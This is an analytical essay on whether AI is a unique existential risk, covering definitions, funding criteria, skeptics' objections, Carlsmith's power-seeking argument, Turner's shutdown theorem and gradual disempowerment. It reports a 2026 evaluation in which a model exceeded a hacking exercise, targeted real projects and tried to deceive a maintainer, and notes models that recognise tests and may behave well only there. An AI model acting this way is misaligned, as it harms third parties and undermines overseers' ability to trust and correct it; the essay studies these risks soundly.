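# Is AI a unique existential risk, and what should funders do about the disagreement?

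## Existential risk and four ways AI could be unique

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Researchers who study these risks usually list advanced artificial intelligence (AI) beside nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts. Some of them make the uniqueness claim, which is that AI differs from every other existential risk in size, in kind, in its effect on the other risks, or in how little anyone does about it. Other people think the danger is very small, or that AI mostly makes older dangers worse, or that nobody can estimate the danger well enough to justify spending money on it. Foundations and private donors cannot wait for agreement, because every year they have to split limited budgets between, for example, research on controlling AI systems and early warning for new diseases.

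### What counts as existential

In the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He contrasted such outcomes with horrible disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years.

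In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia it cannot escape.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Writers differ on how severe the harm must be. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and they give the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as a historical example. A catastrophe counts as existential if humanity cannot recover from it, regardless of the number of deaths. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would therefore be existential even if it killed no one, while a pandemic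 that killed most people would not be if the survivors could rebuild.

Some definitions of "existential risk" are narrower. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress limits the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction, and defines global catastrophic risk separately. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also prefer the extinction-only meaning, because most of the public argument about AI concerns extinction. They complain that both critics and proponents switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying which they mean. The choice of definition matters more for AI than for asteroids. If AI systems took lasting power over humanity and left people alive but helpless, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, but Congress's definition would exclude it. Two forecasters could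 therefore give very different figures for "existential risk from AI" while expecting the same future.

The word "permanent" raises a further difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but that has about a 1% chance of falling. Strictly speaking, humanity's potential has survived. Greaves thinks this should still count as an existential catastrophe, and suggests defining the term by a large loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Greaves also points out that how bad extinction is depends on contested ethics. A disaster that kills everyone is enormously worse than one that kills most people if a donor counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but the gap is much smaller if the donor cares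 mainly about people alive today. The distinction between existential and global catastrophic risk therefore matters less in practice to the second donor.

Lists of possible existential risks tend to be similar. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* from RAND, an American policy research organization, covers six: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress's list of examples has the same natural hazards, along with pandemics, nuclear war and sudden climate change, but refers to "emerging technologies" without naming AI. Most of these could do terrible damage without being existential catastrophes. A nuclear war or pandemic that left survivors would be existential only if they remained at subsistence level and never rebuilt an advanced society. Climate change would have to permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can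 support. Ord thinks the emerging risks from biotechnology and AI could be much greater in the coming century than those from nuclear war or climate change.

AI could pose an existential risk in more than one way. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with an AI model's help, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is the usual explanation for how AI systems might gain lasting power over humanity against its will, which is called an AI takeover. Grey and Segerie add slow changes for which no single actor is responsible, such as growing dependence on AI or the concentration of power in a few hands.

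### How a funder compares causes

The size of a risk is not enough reason by itself for a funder to pay for work on it. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes how its staff choose causes using three criteria. Importance, or scale, is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets. Tractability is how much progress additional money could bring.

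The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours turned scale, tractability and neglectedness into quantities in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. Neglectedness depends on the resources already devoted to the problem. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average dollar. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish because people take the easiest opportunities first. It defines tractability in terms of doublings because it expects each doubling of effort to produce about the same amount of progress.

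Coefficient Giving's comparison of cancer and tuberculosis shows how much neglectedness can matter. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research money. If doubling the research budget for either disease would remove the same fraction of the problem, the next dollar for tuberculosis research would do about twelve times as much good as the next dollar for cancer research.

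The method has several weaknesses that matter for AI. A problem may be short of money for the good reason that nobody knows how to solve it. The answer also depends on how the funder defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because someone has picked out a promising part of a broad field. Similarly, AI will look good if the funder compares the best project against AI takeover with pandemic preparedness as a whole, but it may not if the funder compares "AI safety" as a whole with the best project on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

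AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and some of that work may reduce misalignment. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score to compensate. This is reasonable, but it requires guessing how useful the indirect effort is.

Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving's staff have come to place much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which they have found hard to predict a few years ahead. A funder who does the same will tend to rate work on AI risk more highly, because the possible stakes are very large and the prospects of any given project are hard to judge.

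### Four meanings of "unique"

People who call AI a unique existential risk may be making any of four claims:

1. AI is the most probable source of an existential catastrophe.
2. AI differs in kind, because an AI system could act against people's attempts to stop it.
3. AI decides how the other risks turn out.
4. AI risk is unusually neglected for its size.

These are logically independent, and imaginary cases make it easy to pull them apart.

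AI could be the most probable existential risk without being unique in the other three ways. Suppose AI systems remain tools with no aims of their own, and humanity is most likely to lose its future through a permanent dictatorship built on automated surveillance. Suppose also that governments everywhere already spend heavily to prevent such a dictatorship, and that AI doesn't affect the chance of a pandemic or nuclear war before the dictatorship arrives. People trying to prevent it would then face opposition from human rulers, as in the past, and a new donor might do more good in a less crowded field.

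The claim about kind rests on an argument set out by Swoboda and colleagues. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a capable system may end up with a goal that is slightly or badly wrong. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. So if the operators notice the error and try to switch the system off or retrain it, resisting would help it achieve its goal. If its abilities far exceed theirs, it may succeed.

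A volcano does not anticipate countermeasures and work around them. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but it does not plan. Hostile states are harder to distinguish from AI, since their generals also anticipate countermeasures and work around them. Fear of retaliation is largely what has restrained states. In a reply to critics in *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. That seems right, but much depends on how large the gap in power is. An AI system only somewhat more capable than a well-run state would look much like a familiar adversary.

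A risk can also be different in kind from the others without being large. Suppose an AI system could be built that resists all correction, but the chance of anyone building one this century is one in a million, and hundreds of well-funded researchers already work on preventing it. The system would affect pandemics or war only if someone built it. A funder could agree that no other risk on the list is like it and still give the money to vaccine research.

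The third claim concerns AI's influence on other risks, which could be good or bad. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, includes the hopeful version, that people could use safe and powerful AI to automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. The worrying version, AI as amplifier, is that AI mainly makes existing threats more likely or more severe. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett reports on 18 months of roundtables and consultations about nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyber operations and military uses of AI. Kellett concludes from these discussions with experts, not from measurements, that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks. This conclusion is weaker than the article's title suggests, because Kellett writes that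 AI does not "simply" introduce a new category of risk, which leaves open the possibility that it does that too.

Only this third claim would be true if AI never escaped human control, could not end civilization by itself, and received plenty of government spending on safety, but still helped some laboratories to design vaccines and others to design pathogens. Whether humanity survived the century would depend on the balance between the two. Pandemics would be the most probable cause of extinction, and AI would determine how probable that extinction was. This case also shows how risks can be double-counted. An analyst could classify a plague designed with an AI model as an AI risk or a pandemic risk, but counting it as both would overstate the total.

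AI could also be uniquely neglected even if the other three claims are false. Suppose that AI poses a tenth as much existential risk as pandemics do and receives a hundredth of the money. It would then be ten times as neglected relative to the risk it poses, even if no AI system would ever resist its operators or affect another threat. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives partly historical evidence for neglect: a movement to reduce the risk of nuclear war has existed since the 1950s, while efforts to reduce AI risk are much more recent. A late start is at best a rough guide to neglect, since a young field can attract people and money quickly. Neglect is also the only one of the four claims that funders can make false by acting on it, since more funding would make AI risk less neglected.

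### What skeptics deny

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for AI existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In any story where humanity survives into the far future, at least one premise is false, so these stories can be sorted by which premise fails. *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the skeptics instead, under headings such as "Fizzlers", "Why-skeptics" and "Solvabilists".

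Funders need a classification that covers more than the question of survival, because a person can accept both premises as serious possibilities and still refuse to fund anything. Six denials account for most of the disagreement. The grants in the table are examples.

| What the skeptic denies | Grants most exposed | Grants that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI is coming | Research on controlling superhuman systems | Safeguards against misuse of existing AI models |
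| It would seek power | Research on misalignment | Protection against theft and misuse of AI models |
| Losing control would be catastrophic | Costly efforts to prevent every failure | Plans for detecting failures and recovering from them |
| The risk is separate from older threats | Projects that address only AI takeover | DNA screening; limits on AI in nuclear command |
| Anyone can know its probability | Grants that depend on a precise estimate | Grants that look good across a wide range of estimates |
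| It deserves money now | Nearly all new grants on AI risk | Cheap preparation, such as training researchers |

Someone who is confident enough that such AI is not coming, or that it would not seek power, can have reason to make a different grant. For example, someone who is 90% sure that advanced AI would not seek power has reason to estimate the risk of takeover at a tenth of what it would be if power-seeking were certain. A project to reduce that risk that had looked fifty times as valuable as its rival would still look five times as valuable, but one that had looked three times as valuable would now look less valuable than its rival.

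A skeptic who thinks powerful AI is possible but fifty years away has a reason to fund people and basic research instead of emergency measures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, comes closer to denying that AI would seek power. She calls the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative, and does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

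Much of the risk from AI doesn't depend on AI seeking power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone according to who, if anyone, intends to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Four of these five pathways don't require an AI that intends to kill, so a funder persuaded by Mitchell would still have to consider them.

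Some skeptics doubt that a loss of control would be catastrophic because they expect people to recover. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs such an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's appearance on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks from hostile ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, on the same podcast, argues that there are no second chances, and that permanent safety would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Even if LeCun is right, AI may still pose a global catastrophic risk, which matters a great deal to a donor who wants to protect people alive today but much less to one who gives only to prevent existential catastrophe.

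The other sort of skeptic does not mind if AI replaces humanity. Greaves notes that replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient, or if they go on to create other beings with good lives. It is very uncertain whether either condition would hold, so a funder who takes this argument seriously has a reason to support research on AI sentience before relying on it.

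Koçak and colleagues also studied the sources of such disputes more generally. They used language models to extract 209 conclusions about AI existential risk from the podcast, then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones in more than 9,000 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect rather than values; LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. This suggests that evidence could help, and research on whether AI systems resist correction should interest both camps. But the guests of one podcast are a narrow sample. They also left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and could easily have missed some disagreement about values.

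Funders who see AI as an amplifier of older threats, rather than a separate one, often redirect money without spending less. They can pay for DNA screening from an AI budget or a biosecurity budget, and the screening works equally well. They may even worry about large-scale harm from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive AI takeover with an accumulative path, on which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a triggering event, which could be a familiar one such as a war, causes irreversible collapse. Someone who finds the decisive version absurd can still believe the accumulative one, and would fund the resilience of institutions where a believer in takeover would fund technical research.

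Denying that anyone can know the probability need not change a decision either. A funder who declines every AI grant on these grounds makes the same allocation as one who thinks the probability is near zero. The uncertainty matters if it is wide enough to change which of two projects is better. If the AI project is better at every estimate the funder finds credible, it is not worth waiting for a more accurate one. If it is better at some estimates and worse at others, the funder may prefer to divide the budget or choose a project that helps whether the probability is high or low. The denial is decisive for one kind of donor, who gives only where there is measured evidence of results, but that rule would also exclude much of the work on preventing nuclear war.

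People who deny that AI risk deserves money now do so for different reasons. They may think that the field already has enough money, that no available project would work, or that present harms have a stronger claim. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worry that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from addressing the disruption that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues examine a common version of this argument, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and so distracts from current harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, and they consider the release of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of problem.

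That reply is fair for public debate, where attention to one AI problem may bring attention to another. It is less convincing for a foundation with a fixed budget, which cannot spend the same dollar on both algorithmic bias and AI takeover. Postponement also has a downside. Coefficient Giving's staff have found that a problem that looks intractable in a program's second year may be tractable by the fifth, so early money in a neglected field can have outsize returns.

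## The arguments that AI could disempower humanity

Skeptics who doubt that AI systems would seek power, or who expect people to correct them in time, are usually disputing a step in one argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He assigns a probability to each of the argument's six premises, so readers who disagree can say which premises they doubt and how far their estimates differ from his.

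### Six premises and one number

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They understand the world well enough to work out what they could do with more power, or what would happen if someone tried to switch them off. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

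Every premise is about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: developers can build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
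| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power against their designers' intentions and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that row. A 65% chance that APS systems are possible, multiplied by an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them if they are, gives a 52% chance of both. Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

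The total is a product, so it changes in proportion to each premise. If the other numbers stay the same, doubling alignment difficulty to 80% gives a total of about 10%, and cutting it to 10% gives 1.3%. In practice people rarely have reason to change just one number, since evidence that alignment is hard is also evidence that systems will seek power and that people will struggle to correct them. Even moderate increases to several premises can raise the total substantially. Moving alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%, power-seeking from 65% to 80% and disempowerment from 40% to 60% gives 14%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

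Splitting a forecast into steps can also bias it. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but concedes that this was a weak check because he had spent so long thinking in terms of six. The figure also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as a takeover by systems that lack one of the three properties.

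### Possibility and incentives

Carlsmith's 2021 assessment that existing AI systems lacked planning ability, strategic awareness or both is out of date. People increasingly give AI models long tasks to do without supervision, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes coding agents as already crucial to engineering new AI systems.

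METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined how far AI research has been automated at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one interpretation anyway.

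Forecasts have moved in the same direction. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AI to match competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, whereas experts in a 2023 survey gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Leaving "possibility" at 65% for a deadline as distant as 2070 would need a special reason. But raising it to 95% increases the total only from 5.1% to 7.5%, because possibility was not one of the weaker premises.

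A better objection today is that capable AI may change the world slowly. Skeptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they matter, and people who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread over decades. If they are right, people will have longer to find and fix faults. That is a reason to lower the probability of disempowerment, but it doesn't make APS systems impossible.

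Even if developers can build APS systems, they might have little reason to. Collections of specialized tools that don't plan might do most of the valuable work. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, partly because people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, writing complex code once seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote code were planning at all.

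Proponents reply that running a business or a military campaign largely consists of choosing actions for their consequences, and that customers will pay for systems that can do it. Building a system from specialized parts does not avoid the problem. If one program proposes business plans, another predicts their profits and a third checks that they are legal, the combination behaves like a strategist even though none of the programs is one.

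Governments may add to the pressure. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with general human-level ability, although Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Danger can also weaken the incentive. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training by reward) after a wave of incidents with misaligned models. But neither company has stopped building agents, and the 80% estimate for incentives now looks low.

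### Alignment difficulty and the evidence from 2026

The standard of safety in the third row of the table is fairly modest. An APS system passes if it does not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it will encounter. Developers can therefore succeed by limiting what a system can do or where they use it, even if its objectives are imperfect. Testing should expose many faults, and liability and public anger give companies reasons not to release a system that fails. However, developers train AI systems by selecting for behavior they can measure, without directly controlling the objectives behind it. In Carlsmith's example, a system penalized for lying may learn only to avoid the lies its trainers would catch.

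Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals but argues that a takeover would require far worse errors. In a simple simulated world, one agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Misalignment can also be harmless, as in a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. To pursue a takeover, a system would have to treat human disempowerment as much less bad than it is, or value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh the loss.

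Thorstad thinks primitive agents are poor evidence that language models will go wrong to this extent, because language models understand what people mean. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

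A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted very differently from how it answers in conversation while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing its hacking abilities. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

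Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation.

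This seriously weakens the argument from moral understanding. A model can describe a harm correctly and then cause it, so GPT-4o's good answer about tumors is weak evidence of what such a system would do partway through a long task.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. Mythos 5 overstepped its limits to finish an exercise that people had set, not to gain lasting control for its own purposes. The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do.

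Later models seem better, though it is hard to know how much better. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* listed a model's awareness of whether it is in training or in real use among the preconditions for the danger. A model with this awareness may behave well only in tests. Anthropic found Mythos 5 to be an outlier for recklessness and for what it calls biased reasoning. The company's researchers could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it has declined over time across Anthropic's released models.

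Anthropic has also made a general case that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that staff have failed to notice. If they did, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

In October, three METR researchers examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was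 weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

If AI systems seem safe only because they lack ability, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Better measurements would help, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. So the 2026 evidence doesn't give a precise figure for how difficult alignment is, but it does make a figure near zero hard to defend, at least on the ground that language models know right from wrong.

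### Would misaligned systems seek power?

Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to seek power because of instrumental convergence. Thorstad's main objection is that defenders of this idea treat three claims of very different strength as if they were one.

The weakest claim, goal realization, is that having certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across many goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future in an existential catastrophe. In his well-known statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers goal pursuit directly from goal realization, but the argument for existential risk needs catastrophic goal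 pursuit.

Goal realization is easy to accept, but goal pursuit doesn't follow from it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Catastrophic goal pursuit is even harder to establish. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they fear failure but also because most people don't find the prospect appealing. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences for people that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

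This objection is logically correct, but it weakens Carlsmith's version of the argument less than it weakens some others. His premise is that *some* systems in use will seek power in harmful ways, which could be true even if most kinds of AI system would not. If only a few did, people and other AI systems would have a better chance of stopping them. His premise about disempowerment also concerns the combined effect of many systems. Thousands of them, each taking somewhat more control than its designers intended, could leave people powerless even if none aimed to rule the world.

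The comparison with bank robbery also assumes that AI systems will have something like a human conscience, which is in dispute. People have a conscience because of their evolution and upbringing, and whether training gives AI systems a reliable equivalent is part of the alignment problem. Conscience sometimes fails even in people, and Carlsmith finds little comfort in the history of atrocities committed by intelligent and strategic humans.

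Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues (2021). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

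Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward from the best course of action starting in state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer, and the best policy tends to keep options open. They represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so it offers almost no options.

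Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so by this count most agents would prefer to stay switched on.

Thorstad has three objections. The result is about avoiding shutdown, which matters to the argument mainly if the agent already has goals that threaten people. An agent devoted to saving whales would also want "power" in Turner's sense, which only means being well placed to achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they offer little argument. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

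In another objection, engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than anywhere else, so the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there. Engineers would then have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If that conclusion is absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict what an agent would do about shutdown.

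Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling rewards among states is nothing like the way agents acquire goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would be a robber if those two values were swapped, but that doesn't make the person lucky to be kind. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to arrange the values that produce a criminal, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to have become one.

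Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly answer this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training rules out many bad goals, but it may not determine which of the remaining goals the agent learns. So how much training should reassure us depends on which of those goals agents tend to learn, which a theorem cannot establish.

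The Dreamland case seems to show conclusively that the share of reward functions that favor survival cannot be treated as a probability. But Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on mathematical models of agents that maximize a reward, so the failure of the theorems does not refute the informal argument. Resistance to shutdown would matter even in an agent without catastrophic aims, because switching off a faulty system is the simplest way for people to deal with it.

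Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit. A funder who agrees should lower the probability of power-seeking, but this conclusion doesn't settle by how much. Reducing it from 65% to 10%, with the other premises unchanged, lowers the total from 5.1% to 0.8%. To bring the total below 0.1% through this premise alone, the funder would have to put power-seeking at about 1.3% or less. That would take positive evidence that AI systems will be restrained, not just gaps in the arguments that they will seek power.

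### From damage to disempowerment

Humanity could survive a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that power-seeking on this scale would go on to disempower nearly everyone. An AI system trying to take control would need computing power, money and either human labor or automated factories. It would also have to hide its activities or overcome opposition, including from other AI systems working for people. Even if it outperformed the best individual, it might not outperform a large organization with good technology. People have also backed away from dangerous technologies before, including human cloning and, after serious accidents, nuclear power.

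So humanity might suffer a series of worsening failures and correct each one. As a small example, AISI responded to the July incident by no longer giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests and by improving its monitoring.

That failure was harmless and cheap to correct. Correction is much slower when it is expensive and many parties have to agree. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, but the problem is still unsolved. Carlsmith adds that warnings may become rarer as AI systems improve, because more capable systems can better predict which attempts people would detect. Fewer visible failures might then mean that the systems have become safer, or only that they have become better at avoiding detection. Rapid progress makes these problems worse, and its most likely cause is the automation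 of AI research.

"Disempowerment" also covers more than one outcome. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of it and argues that many cases could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For instance, people might lose much of their influence over events but still live well and have a chance of regaining that influence.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage even where their formal rights are weak, but they would lose that leverage if AI did the work better and more cheaply. States that live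 on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since rulers who don't need taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to those citizens.

No one has to intend this result. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that limits automation worries about falling behind its neighbors. Changes in one area also weaken the remedies in another. For example, voters might try to protect their place in the economy through regulation, but by then AI may be writing most of what they read, and the companies that profit from automation may have the most influence over the state. Unlike the accumulative path to collapse, this one needs no war or other triggering event, and the economy could keep growing as people lose their say in what it produces.

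Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt such scenarios. AI systems that don't seek power won't resist when people try to take it back, so it is hard to see why people would fail to notice the problem and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that noticing the problem may not be enough. Any company or country that reversed course alone would put itself at a disadvantage, and people would have to act through institutions that no longer depended on them.

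This argument is less convincing if people still own the companies, can still vote, and have AI advisers that faithfully serve their interests, because they may then keep a good deal of control without doing any of the work. But property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and there is no precedent for a state that protects the rights of a whole population it has no use for. The evidence is historical analogy and economic reasoning, which makes it hard to put a probability on the scenario. A funder should still add its probability to the total from the six premises, because Carlsmith explicitly left out catastrophes that do not center on power-seeking. Research that makes individual AI systems do what their owners want would not prevent this scenario.

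### The value of AI successors

Carlsmith's last premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He assigns it 95%, which leaves little probability that AI systems would make good use of the future. Ord's definition allows more for that possibility because he counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". A civilization of worthy AI successors might therefore fulfill humanity's potential instead of destroying it. Whether it did would depend largely on whether the successors were sentient.

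Some optimists expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to arrive at the same values, perhaps because those values are objectively right, but Carlsmith doubts it. Making a program built to lose at chess more intelligent makes it better at losing, and it doesn't come to see winning or relieving poverty as a worthier aim. Values might still converge for other reasons, for example because intelligent agents find it useful to cooperate. But an AI system far stronger than people has little need of their cooperation, so this gives people little protection.

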